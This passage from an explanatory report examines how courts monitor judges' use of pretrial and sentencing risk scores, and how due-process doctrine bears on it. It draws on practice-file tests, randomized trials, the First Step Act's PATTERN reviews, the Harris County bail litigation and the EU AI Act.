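A defense lawyer could still use questions from the note that accompanies the draft. Under the note, judges would consider whether the system's data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. A judge at a bail or sentencing hearing can ask the same questions before giving a score any weight.

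## Monitoring, feedback and resources

A defense lawyer can correct a mistake in her client's score, but she can't tell whether the judge weighed the score or simply followed it. If a New Orleans judge orders Level 4 for Reed, as recommended, the judge may have considered the hospital stay and decided that the new arrest mattered more, or may not have read past the recommendation. To tell the difference, the lawyer would need to know what the judge would have ordered if the printout had recommended Level 2, but a hearing produces only one order. Deference can therefore be detected only by comparing many cases, and the court has to keep records that make the comparison possible.

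### What a court should record

If the judge ordered Level 2 for Reed, a useful record of his case might look like this:

| Item | Entry for Reed | What administrators can check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and inputs | 4 and 4, with one missed hearing | Whether staff scored him correctly |
| Recommendation | Level 4 | Whether judges accept harsh and lenient advice equally often |
| Decision | Level 2 | How often judges depart, and in which direction |
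| Reason | In the hospital on the day of the hearing | Whether the judge applies the same reason in similar cases |
| Judge | A code number | Whether one judge's habits differ from colleagues' |
| Time spent | Four minutes | Whether unusual cases get more attention |
| Outcome | Came to court, no new arrest | Whether departures turn out well |

With a few hundred such records, administrators could compare each judge's decisions on either side of a cutoff, as researchers did for the mid-Atlantic city as a whole. If one judge's release rate fell from 95% to 10% between people with almost identical records, that judge would almost certainly be deferring to the score. Administrators could also use the judge's reasons to help detect selective citation. For example, an analyst could pull every case involving a gun and check whether the judge mentions the gun only when the score is low.

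The time a judge spends on a file is weaker evidence of deliberation, because the judge may leave the file open over lunch or settle an easy case in seconds. It would be more telling if a judge spent no longer on files that contained something odd than on other files.

Breaking the figures down by charge can also show what judges are disagreeing about. In 2016 a journalist reviewed more than 1,500 cases in Chicago and found that judges had departed from a new pretrial instrument's recommendations 85% of the time. In gun possession cases, judges set bail for 98% of suspects, while the instrument recommended it for about 5%. This gap seems to reflect a firm view about guns more than inattention, so more training on how to read the score would probably not change it.

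### Practice files with known errors

Court records rarely show which scores were wrong, so they can't show whether judges notice the errors. Practice files could show this. They are invented or old cases that judges decide as an exercise, and testers plant errors in some of them. One file might contain Reed's record with another man's assault conviction added, along with a birth date that doesn't match.

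Suppose three judges each decide 60 files, choosing between release with reminders and release under supervision. The testers use only cases in which a panel of experienced judges, given the true record, agrees on the right order. For each judge, they randomly choose 20 files to carry no recommendation, 20 to carry a correct one and 20 to carry one made wrong by a planted error.

| Judge | Right order with no recommendation | Followed a correct recommendation | Followed a wrong recommendation |
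|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Evans | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Foster | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Davis defers to the recommendations, following wrong ones almost as often as correct ones. Evans benefits from the correct ones and rejects most of the wrong ones, as a deliberating judge should. Foster also rejects most of the wrong ones, but she does no better with a correct recommendation than with none, so she is probably ignoring them. If every file carried a recommendation, an analyst could easily mistake her neglect for deliberation.

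Ordinary court data would barely distinguish Davis from Evans. If 5% of the recommendations in real cases are wrong, Davis would follow about 90% of all recommendations and Evans about 87%. The practice files distinguish the two clearly, but they are less reliable for distinguishing Evans from Foster, because the difference between 18 and 14 out of 20 could be due to chance.

Judges who know they are in an exercise may read more carefully than they do in a crowded courtroom, so the results would probably understate deference. No court appears to have published a test of this kind. The closest experiment, the one with altered COMPAS scores, tested laypeople and included no mismatched birth date for them to find.

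### Randomizing by case or by judge

To learn whether a procedure changes decisions, a court has to compare cases with it and without it. The court can randomly assign the procedure to individual cases, as Dane County did with the PSA, or to judges or entire courts. Assigning by case works even with one judge and prevents differences between judges from distorting the result. But a judge who must write reasons in even-numbered cases may get used to looking for reasons and do so in odd-numbered cases too. The trial would then underestimate the procedure's effect.

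Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a trial's design can also change how readily a judge follows a score. Most researchers treat this readiness as a fixed trait of the judge. Raji and Liu let it depend on what she has seen so far:

- **Exposure:** She follows scores more readily if more of her cases come with one, because people like to decide every case in the same way.
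- **Capacity:** She responds less as she sees more "high risk" predictions, because she can act on only so many.
- **Trust:** She responds less as she sees more of the predictions turn out wrong.

Suppose a judge would require cash bail 20 percentage points more often if she followed every recommendation. When she disagrees with a recommendation, her chance of following it is 10% plus 30% times the share of her cases that come with a score. In a trial that gives her scores in half her cases, that chance is 25%, so the trial measures a 5-point increase in cash bail. If the court then gives her a score in every case, the chance rises to 40% and the increase to 8 points. In general, such a trial underestimates the effect of giving scores in every case by *aρ*/2, where *a* is the strength of the exposure effect (0.3 here) and *ρ* is the change in cash bail if she followed every recommendation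 (0.2).

A capacity limit makes the trial overstate the scores' effect, because once every case has a score, the judge sees twice as many high-risk predictions and responds less to each.

The researchers in Dane County checked whether showing the PSA in one case affected decisions in later ones, and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the check, which reorders the cases, can't detect an effect of the judge's average exposure to scores, because the judge receives scores in half the cases whatever their order.

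Raji and Liu also used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond in these ways. Changing how the scores were distributed among the judges altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but made little difference for white men. Since the simulated judges follow rules that Raji and Liu wrote, the simulation shows that an experiment's design could matter a great deal, but not that it did in Dane County. The trust model also suggests that if half of the recommendations printed in practice files are wrong, judges may become more suspicious than they would be in court.

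Raji and Liu want more trials that randomize judges as well as cases. Such a trial could give some judges a score in every case, some in half and some in none, which would measure the exposure effect directly. Because judges vary so much, the trial would need many of them. If their rates of cash bail had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, it would need roughly 100 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point change, and Virginia has only 161 circuit judges. A smaller state could start the procedure in different courts on randomly chosen dates, then compare each court's decisions before and after.

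### Kentucky's reports to the chief justice

Some courts have begun to monitor their judges. Kentucky, for example, does so by choice, and Harris County, Texas, does so under a consent decree. Kentucky's Supreme Court had already tried requiring written reasons when, in 2017, it asked the state's pretrial services agency to send the chief justice biannual reports on how judges were using risk assessment.

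At the same time, the court took many cases away from judges through its administrative release program, which lets some people leave jail after arrest without a judge's decision. West (2017), in *The Next Step in Pretrial Release Is Here*, told Kentucky's public defenders to expect many more of their misdemeanor clients to get out before their first appearance. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, the program has been mandatory for most misdemeanors since 2017 and optional for many low-level felonies. For minor charges, the state avoided the problem of deliberation by no longer trying to persuade judges to use the recommendation.

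The change also makes any report on judges harder to interpret. Suppose judges agree with the recommendation in 90% of 40 easy cases and 50% of 60 hard ones, or 66% overall. If the program then releases the 40 easy defendants automatically, the agreement rate falls to 50%, even though judges decide the hard cases as they did before. A chief justice would need separate figures for each type of charge to avoid blaming judges for the drop.

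Kentucky's court administrators also publish figures for individual courts. Statewide, courts offered release without money bail about 39% of the time in 2017. The courts for Boyle and Mercer counties had offered it at the lowest rates in the state for years, according to The Advocate-Messenger's *Study says Kentucky's 50th Circuit Court has been discriminating against poor defendants*. The article also reported signs that one judge there was starting to release more people. Publicity may have contributed to that change, but no published study appears to show whether the figures, or the reports to the chief justice, changed what judges do.

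### The First Step Act

The First Step Act, a federal law of 2018, demands far more openness. It requires the Department of Justice to publish PATTERN, the instrument it uses to assess federal prisoners, and to review it every year. PATTERN sorts prisoners into four levels of risk. Prison officials, not judges, use it, and rules tie some consequences to a prisoner's level. An eligible prisoner earns 10 days of credit toward early release or transfer out of prison for every 30 days in which he qualifies, or 15 days if he stays at minimum or low risk.

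The first review, published in January 2021, reported errors in the scoring and coding of PATTERN's risk factors, and the department rebuilt the tool. The fourth, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019. It reports AUCs of 0.745 to 0.776, higher than is usual for pretrial instruments.

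The same review contains evidence of racial bias. Among men whom PATTERN rated medium risk, 63% of white men and 55% of Black men were arrested again or returned to federal prison within three years. The same rating therefore overstated Black men's risk compared with white men's. Officials have known about this since at least 2021 and have changed the cutoffs between risk levels to reduce the effect. But the over-prediction for Black men and women has since worsened, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Researchers hope to have PATTERN predict convictions instead of arrests, but they don't yet know whether they can get the data.

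All four reviews studied people who left prison before officials began using PATTERN in January 2020, so they could test its predictions but not how officials respond to them. GAO looked at some of what officials do and found poor records. Staff completed the first risk assessment on time for only about 75% of 57,902 new prisoners. In one file, a man spent over 200 days on a waiting list for a program that lasts six to nine months, then apparently finished it in a day. Records like that can't show whether prisoners are getting the programs they need.

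The law's requirements are also weakening. The department's duty to report to Congress each year expired in 2025. When GAO published its findings, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' list of reviews included none newer than September 2024. The Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) has since announced an office to monitor compliance with the act and evaluate programs. Because the office reports to the bureau's director, it can't replace outside reviews.

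### Feedback to judges

Judges could also learn from records of their own cases. A judge tends to hear about a released defendant only when something has gone wrong, so one who wrongly treats an out-of-state address as a sign of danger could go on doing so for 20 years. A yearly report could show her that the out-of-state defendants she released came back to court as often as the others.

Experiments provide little support for giving feedback after each case. It did not improve predictions in Green and Chen's experiment. This isn't very surprising, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a prediction was sensible. A defendant with a 20% risk of missing court will usually turn up. A summary of several hundred cases would be more informative, but no known study has tested one on judges.

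A summary that covers only released people would push judges toward detention, because it would list every failure after release but no needless detentions. Administrators could balance it with outcomes for people whom other judges released. Suppose a judge detained 30 people with a score of 5, while her colleagues released 100 people with that score, 60 of whom came to court and were not arrested again. If the two groups were otherwise alike, she probably detained about 18 people needlessly.

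Making such figures public could backfire. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges during competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then went back to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. A court that measured only agreement with recommendations would have recorded an improvement in those weeks, although judges had jailed more people for little apparent benefit.

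This fits Albright's explanation that judges follow recommendations to avoid blame, although judges who simply became harsher before an election would produce the same pattern. Either way, a court that wants judges to learn from their figures should probably send each judge her own results privately and publish only court-wide results. The public would then find it harder to hold a bad judge to account, which is a real drawback where voters choose judges.

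### When jail is the only option

Feedback can also make judges look worse because of a shortage of treatment places they didn't cause. Suppose two judges each sentence 100 low-risk offenders. One works in a county with treatment places for 90 of them and gives alternative sentences to 72. The other has places for 50 and gives alternative sentences to 45. A table of agreement rates would show 72% for the first judge and 45% for the second. Yet when a place was available, the second judge used it 90% of the time and the first only 80%. A fair report would count cases with no available place separately.

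In *Assessing Risk* (2019), Garrett and Monahan compared sentences in Virginia with the strength of local mental health and drug treatment services, measured by patients served, capacity and spending per person. The likelihood that a judge would choose an alternative without jail rose from 44% in the places with the fewest resources to 71% in those with the most. These percentages probably describe only people who received some kind of alternative sentence, because just 42% of low-risk offenders statewide received one.

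The finding is a correlation, and places that spend more on treatment may also have more lenient judges or less serious cases. But it is consistent with what the judges reported. Three-quarters said more alternatives would change how they sentenced, and one wrote that "bona fide alternative programs must first exist". Another complained that a referral for mental health care took thirteen weeks just to reach the first interview.

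A score is useful to a judge only if it could change what she does. Suppose she will keep a drug offender out of jail if his chance of reoffending is below 20%, and that the chance is 25% under ordinary probation and 15% with treatment. In a county with a treatment program, she has to consider questions such as whether he will attend and whether the estimate fits him. Without a program, she may study the score carefully and still send him to jail. The court's records would then show that she overrode a low-risk recommendation, just as they would if she had ignored the score. For judges like her, a county would do more good by paying for treatment than by redesigning the form.

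### Proving that oversight works

Courts usually adopt an instrument first and study its effects later, if at all. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that they should study its effects before adopting it. Green, who also worked on the Green and Chen experiments, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that direct officials to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. He also thinks such policies make a flawed algorithm seem safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the official who used it.

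Green proposes that an agency take two steps before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish this explanation and wait for public review and approval. Without this evidence, the agency could not use the algorithm, even if a person made the final decision.

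Few of the procedures that courts now rely on would pass a test of whether they improve decisions. The Dane County trial found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions, and no experiment has shown that the warnings required by *Loomis* help people decide better.

One objection is that a court can't gather this evidence without using the instrument on real defendants. Green's rule would need an exception for limited trials of the instrument, with an end date and a plan to publish the results. Another objection is that small counties can't afford such a trial and have too few judges to learn much from one. They could rely on results from elsewhere, but the contrast between Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city suggests that one court's findings may not apply in another.

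A more serious objection is that the rule requires evidence for using a score but no evidence that judges decide well without one. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than officials. If a county must wait years for proof, its judges will go on setting money bail by instinct. The objection is strongest where the instrument can only help the defendant. A county that wants to use low scores to release people sooner could reasonably start with modest evidence and monitor the results, but one that wants to use high scores to detain people should have to meet Green's standard first. The people it wrongly detains will never appear in its records as mistakes.

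## Due process review of the whole procedure

Few American courts have had to meet a standard like Green's before using risk scores. But people a court has jailed can sue afterwards and argue that its whole procedure denies them due process. If they win, a judge can order changes to how the court decides every case.

### One decision or thousands

Suppose a judge detains Reed and he appeals. The higher court would consider only his case and would probably uphold the order, because a judge who is free to reject a recommendation needs only a plausible reason to do so. The prosecution might also end before the appeal is decided.

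In a class action, people in Reed's position sue together over a county's general practice. They usually rely on Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue local governments over policies and customs that violate the Constitution. They can use evidence that would prove little in one person's case, such as how long hearings last, how often officials reject recommendations, and whether the results vary with the facts.

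This kind of review also makes it easier to tell whether a score mattered. In *State v. Loomis*, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* argues that this reasoning is paradoxical, because a court that may use a secret score only when the sentence would be the same without it has no reason to use it. With records from many cases, a reviewing court could check such a statement by estimating the score's influence, as researchers did in Dane County.

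### The *Mathews* test

George Eldridge received federal disability benefits until 1972, when officials decided from questionnaires and medical reports that he was no longer disabled. He argued that they owed him a hearing before they stopped the payments. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), and told courts to weigh three things when someone asks for an extra safeguard:

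1. the private interest that the person could lose
2. the risk of losing it by mistake under the existing procedure, and how much the safeguard would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard

One can write this as an inequality, although courts rarely put numbers in it. If a safeguard cuts the chance of a mistake from *p*₀ to *p*₁, each mistake does harm *L*, and the safeguard costs *c* per case, due process requires it when

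(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*

The Court added that it considers the risk of error "as applied to the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Even one person's claim therefore requires some evidence about the system. An official could re-examine Eldridge to find out whether he was disabled, but only comparisons across many cases can show how often a bail procedure jails people needlessly.

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the law professor Jerry Mashaw objected that the *Mathews* test gives little weight to anything but accuracy. An official who jails a man without letting him speak arguably wrongs him even if the decision is correct. In *Medina v. California* (1992), the Supreme Court declined to apply the test to a state's rules of criminal procedure and used a standard more favorable to the state, but lower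 courts have still applied *Mathews* to bail.

### Disclosure, counsel and written reasons

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to justify under *Mathews*. Reed has not been convicted, and he could lose his job if he spends a few days in jail. Without the scoring sheet, his lawyer could not discover that another man's conviction had raised his score from 4 to 6. Suppose 2% of sheets contain a mistake that would lead to four needless days in jail, and lawyers who see the sheet catch half of them. Disclosure would then save an average of 58 minutes of jail per defendant, and sending the file would take a minute or so. If the instrument is secret, the vendor's commercial interest also weighs against disclosure. But the county chose that instrument, and a court can order the lawyer not to share what she sees.

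Counsel costs much more but probably prevents more mistakes, as the Allegheny County experiment suggests. In *Rothgery v. Gillespie County* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the right to counsel begins with a defendant's first appearance before a judge, but it has still not decided whether a lawyer must be present at that appearance.

In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the Supreme Court used the *Mathews* test to weigh the value of a lawyer. A South Carolina court had jailed a father for not paying child support. The Supreme Court found no automatic right to a lawyer at public expense where the other parent had none either. But it held that the father should have had other safeguards instead, such as notice that his ability to pay was critical, a form for his financial details and an express finding on whether he could pay.

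At a bail hearing, the judge could hand Reed a plain copy of his scoring sheet and ask whether each entry was right. Reed would probably spot the other man's assault conviction, but he would be much less likely to realize that the score is weak evidence of future violence. Cheap substitutes for a lawyer therefore work best for catching wrong inputs.

Written reasons are harder to assess because no trial has measured how many mistakes they prevent, but the Supreme Court has valued them in other settings. Under *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974), a prisoner who loses time off his sentence for misconduct must receive a written statement of the evidence and reasons. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Court upheld detention without bail in federal cases and listed written findings among the safeguards that made the procedure fair. It would be odd if an unconvicted defendant facing jail had a weaker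 claim to written reasons than a prisoner facing the loss of time off his sentence. In Texas, however, the claim failed because of the burden of providing them.

### Bail hearings in Harris County

Police in Harris County, which includes Houston, arrested Maranda ODonnell in 2016 for driving with an invalid license. She could not afford her $2,500 bail and became the lead plaintiff in a class action on behalf of poor people arrested for misdemeanors.

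The county's written rules looked careful. According to Clement (2018), in *ODonnell v. Harris County*, prosecutors proposed an amount from a bail schedule, but the hearing officers who set bail were not allowed to apply the schedule mechanically. They had to consider the individual, including the charge, the danger to the community and what the person could pay. After eight days of hearings, the trial judge, Lee Rosenthal, found that the officials did something quite different:

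| Under the rules | In practice |
|---|---|
| Hearing officers assess each person | Hearings often lasted seconds, and arrestees were under instructions not to speak |
| The bail schedule is only a guide | Officers required the scheduled amount as secured bail about 90% of the time |
| Pretrial staff advise on release | Officers rejected 66% of recommendations for release on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front |
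| A county judge reviews the bail | Judges changed the amount or granted an unsecured bond in less than 1% of cases |

The officers were neglecting one source of advice and deferring to another. They usually ignored the pretrial staff, then required whatever the schedule listed.

The 66% figure alone would not have proved this, because the median judge in Kentucky rejected recommendations for lenient bail about as often. A thoughtful officer might also have distrusted the county's instrument, which gave as many points for not owning a car as for a past offense or a missed hearing. But an officer who weighs each case before rejecting advice should reach varied results, and in Harris County the result was nearly always the scheduled amount, even when the officer knew the person could not pay it.

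Clement, writing for the Fifth Circuit, first had to identify the liberty the county was taking away. Rosenthal had read Texas law as giving people charged with misdemeanors a right to release before trial. Clement read it more narrowly, as giving them only a right to bail that balances their freedom against the court's need for them to return. Officials could therefore set bail that a poor person couldn't pay, but not merely to keep him in jail.

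Clement then applied *Mathews* and held that the county's procedure did not protect people from that abuse, because officers imposed secured bail on poor people "almost automatically". The procedure therefore violated due process. She held that it also violated equal protection, because a rich person and a poor person with the same charge and history would get the same bail, but only the rich person could pay it and be released.

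The county had to give people notice, a chance to speak and offer evidence within 48 hours of arrest, and a reasoned decision by an impartial official. Rosenthal had set a 24-hour deadline and required a written statement of the evidence whenever an officer found that secured bail was the only reasonable option.

### The price of written reasons

Clement rejected the written statements because police had arrested more than 50,000 people for misdemeanors in 2015, and she thought 50,000 written opinions a year would do more harm than good. At five minutes each, they would take the county's hearing officers about 4,170 additional hours a year, which averages 11 hours a day and equals roughly two full-time jobs.

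If an hour in jail counts the same as an hour of an officer's work, the statements would justify the time they take by preventing 58 needless three-day detentions a year, or about one for every 860 arrests. Nobody knows whether they would prevent that many, and they might prevent none if all 50,000 consisted only of the words "flight risk."

The figure of 50,000 also overstates the burden, because Rosenthal wanted a statement only for secured bail. If officers had needed to write only when they set bail that someone couldn't pay, and that happened in 40% of cases, the total would be about 1,670 hours. It would fall further as they stopped setting bail automatically. Clement's point about delay was better, since a slower hearing can keep everyone in jail longer. A court could reduce that delay by hearing the easy releases first.

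Clement required officials to state "individualized, case-specific reasons" for setting bail that would keep a poor person in jail, but did not require written statements. A spoken reason might take a minute, and a recording would preserve it. But Garrett and Monahan pointed out that the remedy would change nothing if officials gave such reasons and kept setting the same bail.

### The consent decree

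Clement also vacated Rosenthal's injunction, because it went beyond fixing the procedure and effectively abolished secured bail for poor people charged with misdemeanors. Rosenthal issued a revised version, but the Fifth Circuit suspended four sections of it for the same reason in *O'Donnell v. Harris County* (2018), a later decision in the same case.

In November 2018, voters replaced the judges who had been defending the old system, and the new judges dropped the appeal and settled. Rosenthal approved the settlement in November 2019 as a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. Under the decree, most people charged with misdemeanors leave jail before trial without paying cash bail (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*).

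The decree goes further than Clement's ruling because parties to a settlement can agree to more than the Constitution requires. It also addresses the problem of deliberation mostly by removing the decision, as Kentucky's administrative release program does. Most people now go home under a general rule, without a hearing officer weighing their risk. Those who need an individual decision, such as many people accused of domestic violence, get a hearing. The Harris County Public Defender's Office reports in *On the U.S. District Court Decision* (2026) that it represents everyone who appears before a magistrate after arrest.

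Civil Rights Corps, which represented the plaintiffs, credits the agreement with more liberty, greater public safety and savings of millions of dollars a year. Because the organization is an interested party, its account needs support, and Paul Heaton's *The Effects of Misdemeanor Bail Reform* (2022) provides some. Heaton studied the earlier injunction and found more releases and fewer guilty pleas, with no rise in later prosecutions. Courts can learn little from these results about how to make officials weigh a score, since the reforms reduced the number of people whose release depended on an official's judgment.

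The decree also requires the county to collect data, and in 2020 Rosenthal appointed Brandon Garrett as monitor to report on whether judges comply. Garrett and Monahan had already praised the proposed decree for providing the continuing oversight that Clement's ruling lacked.

### What is left of *ODonnell*

Harris County officials had argued from the start that the case did not belong in federal court. Under *Younger v. Harris* (1971), federal courts generally stay out of pending state prosecutions if the defendant can raise his constitutional claims in the state court. Clement held that this rule did not apply, because a criminal trial does not review how the county sets bail.

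In *Daves v. Dallas County* (2023), the full Fifth Circuit overruled Rosenthal on that point and said the federal courts should never have decided *ODonnell*. By then the decree had been in force for more than three years. In August 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton asked her to end it, citing *Daves* and two state laws that restrict release without cash. Four of the county's sixteen misdemeanor judges later joined him, while the other twelve supported the decree.

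Rosenthal planned to hear the four judges' motion after the November 2026 judicial election. The Fifth Circuit majority in *In re Honorable Paula Goodhart* (2026) ordered Rosenthal to consider the judges' *Younger* argument well before the election and to follow *Daves*. Judge Stephen Higginson dissented, arguing that an appeals court should not run a trial judge's calendar and that a final decree more than six years old raised different questions. In *Maranda Lynn ODonnell, et al., Applicants v. Linda Garcia* (2026), the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order. The county supported them, but Justice Samuel Alito refused on September 9.

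On October 5, Rosenthal denied the requests to end the decree. Rosenthal's reason, Nguyen reports, was that Paxton and the four judges had waited years after *Daves* and so had not acted "within a reasonable time". Any appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, which has already declared that the case should not have been in federal court.

Although *Daves* did not reject Clement's view that automatic bail violates due process, it made that view very hard to use in the federal courts of Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, where judges will now usually decline to hear such a case. People there would have to sue in state court. State judges elsewhere have been willing to regulate bail procedure. The highest courts of Nevada, in *Valdez-Jimenez v. Eighth Judicial District Court* (2020), and California, in *In re Humphrey* (2021), require judges to put their reasons on the record.

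### *Walker v. City of Calhoun*

The federal appeals court for Georgia, Alabama and Florida took a narrower approach than Clement. Police in Calhoun, Georgia, arrested Maurice Walker in 2015 for being a pedestrian under the influence of alcohol. He could not pay the standard bail of $160 and spent six days in jail. After he sued, the city's court adopted a rule that anyone who couldn't pay would have a hearing within 48 hours, with a lawyer, and would be released if they proved they were poor.

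The trial judge thought this was too slow and ordered a decision within 24 hours. In *Walker v. City of Calhoun* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit overturned that order. It held that a decision within 48 hours was presumptively constitutional and that the city could hold a hearing instead of a quicker review of sworn statements. Garrett and Monahan object that the court considered only whether there would be a hearing, not which criteria the judge would follow or how good the decisions would be.

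The two cases are easier to reconcile than this criticism implies. Calhoun's rule was new and provided for the release of people who proved that they were poor. Rosenthal had statistics and accounts of hearings showing that officials ignored their own rules. The Fifth Circuit might well have approved Harris County's procedure if it had seen only the written version.

*Walker* still makes a court's practice harder to challenge, because plaintiffs may have to wait until a rule that looks fair has produced a bad record. In *Schultz v. Alabama* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit also overturned an injunction against an Alabama county's bail procedure.

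### Does due process require consistent decisions?

Garrett and Monahan think courts should go further than either case. In their view, due process and equal protection require assurances of consistency and reliability, as well as an official who considers the right factors and gives some reason. They want closer scrutiny of judges who routinely ignore risk assessments, much as appeals courts look harder at sentences outside the guidelines.

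The Virginia findings show why consistency matters. One judge gave alternative sentences to 7% of low-risk offenders and another to 85%. If their offenders were similar, the two judges would disagree about at least 78 of every 100 low-risk offenders. A hearing before either judge might look fair, yet whether an offender went to prison would depend largely on which judge he had.

Some precedents support this argument. In *Salerno*, the Supreme Court stressed that the federal detention procedures were designed to make predictions of danger more accurate. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge in Idaho held that a formula for setting disabled people's Medicaid budgets violated due process, partly because the state had built it on unreliable data. But that case did not involve an official who disagreed with a reliable formula.

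Most of the case law is less helpful, because due process usually guarantees a fair way of reaching a decision and doesn't require two judges to reach the same one. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a death sentence despite statistics showing racial disparities in Georgia's capital sentencing, and accepted that some disparity in sentencing is inevitable. Garrett and Monahan acknowledge that the Due Process Clause gives little definite guidance on risk assessment. Gouldin observes that even successful pretrial reforms have mostly left judges with wide discretion.

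Due process protections are also weaker after conviction. A sentencing judge may choose within a legal range, and an offender's rights mostly concern the accuracy of the information behind that choice. Prisoners seeking parole have even weaker rights. In *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), two California prisoners argued that too little evidence supported the decisions to keep them in prison. The Supreme Court held that due process required only a chance to speak and a statement of reasons, and the prisoners had received both. A parole board could therefore use a risk score inconsistently without violating the federal Constitution.

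Even if courts accepted the argument, penalizing neglect could lead to deference instead. Suppose a reviewer in Harris County had investigated every officer who rejected more than 20% of the pretrial staff's recommendations. An officer who had been rejecting recommendations without weighing them could have avoided investigation by approving them all, still without weighing them. She would have approved even a recommendation against release for someone whose score was high because he didn't own a car.

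A reviewing court could reduce this danger by looking at what changes an official's decisions. It might compare cases that are similar except that some defendants had a document, such as a hospital record, explaining a missed hearing. If the official's decisions change with neither the recommendation nor such documents, he is probably applying a schedule. If they change only with the recommendation, he is deferring to it. Consistency should mean giving the same fact similar weight in similar cases, so a judge could still reject a score that omits something important.

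### Due process for software

A bail hearing is also a poor place to dispute rules that apply to everyone. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Keats Citron argued that government software mixes making rules with deciding individual cases, which the law treats separately. Officials normally have to publish a rule and invite comments when they make it, and they owe a person notice and a hearing when they decide that person's case. Programmers can change a rule while writing code, without following either procedure. Citron described benefits software in Colorado that programmers had written with hundreds of incorrect rules.

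Release matrices raise the same problem. Reed would face closer supervision in New Orleans than in Calaveras County because two local teams made different policy choices. His lawyer can't reopen those choices in a five-minute hearing. Under Citron's approach, the public would debate the matrix before a court adopts it, and the hearing would address whether the matrix suits Reed.

She also proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that officials learn about automation bias and explain in detail how much they relied on a computer's output. The explanation would help only if it referred to the facts of the case.

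Software also changes how costs and benefits balance under *Mathews*, because a mistake in a scoring formula will recur in every case. If a county with 50,000 arrests a year pays an expert $50,000 to check the formula, the check costs a dollar per arrest. A court that weighed the full $50,000 against the benefit to Reed alone would almost never order it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Procedural Due Process* (2025), Garrett argued that the government owes people the same notice and opportunity to be heard when it hands a task to an AI system. He favors systems that people can interpret, as he did in his work with Cynthia Rudin on "glass box" tools. Under the third *Mathews* factor, a government that could have bought an interpretable tool has a weak claim that explaining its decisions is too burdensome. Interpretability helps less when judges understand a tool but neglect it.

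### Duties in Canada and Europe

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada placed the duty to check a tool on the agency that uses it. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected that the federal prison service assessed him with five psychological and actuarial tools that nobody had shown to be valid for Indigenous prisoners. A majority of the court agreed that the service had broken a statute requiring it to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known about the concern for years and had kept using the tools without doing the research to resolve it.

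Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were wrong about Indigenous people. By contrast, the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* responded to a lack of local validation by requiring a caution in the report. Ewert won only a declaration that the service had broken the law. The court in his case rejected his constitutional claims for lack of evidence and did not order the service to release him or stop using the tools. The service's duty also came from a statute on prisons, so it does not directly control what a sentencing judge may read.

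The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers several kinds of tools that courts and other justice agencies might use:

| Tool | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned since February 2025 |
| Helps police, prison or probation services assess the risk of reoffending, but not solely through profiling | High risk |
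| Helps a judge research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case | High risk |
| Does purely administrative work, such as removing names from rulings | Generally not high risk |

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another provision gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role.

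An amendment has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the tools listed here, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

It is also unclear whether the Act's duties would cover an instrument like the PSA. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. PSA software adds up points from a fixed table, but the points came from a statistical analysis of past cases. If such instruments fall outside the Act, a court could avoid the Act's duties by using a simple checklist, which judges may follow as unthinkingly as a more complex tool.

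Article 14 addresses deference to scores but does little about judges who ignore them or cite them selectively. Experiments on *Loomis*-style warnings suggest that making a judge aware of automation bias may not prevent it. Regulators would need to see tests of how judges use a system before accepting that human oversight of it works.

American courts that want a standard before a lawsuit imposes one can use voluntary guidance. In March 2026, the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy research organization, released a framework to help agencies decide whether and how to use AI tools. It followed with three worked examples on police reports, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and the classification of state prisoners. *Critical Case Studies* (2026), by the Council's task force, explains that the same technology can raise different questions depending on the user, the purpose, the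 people affected, and the capacity for oversight.

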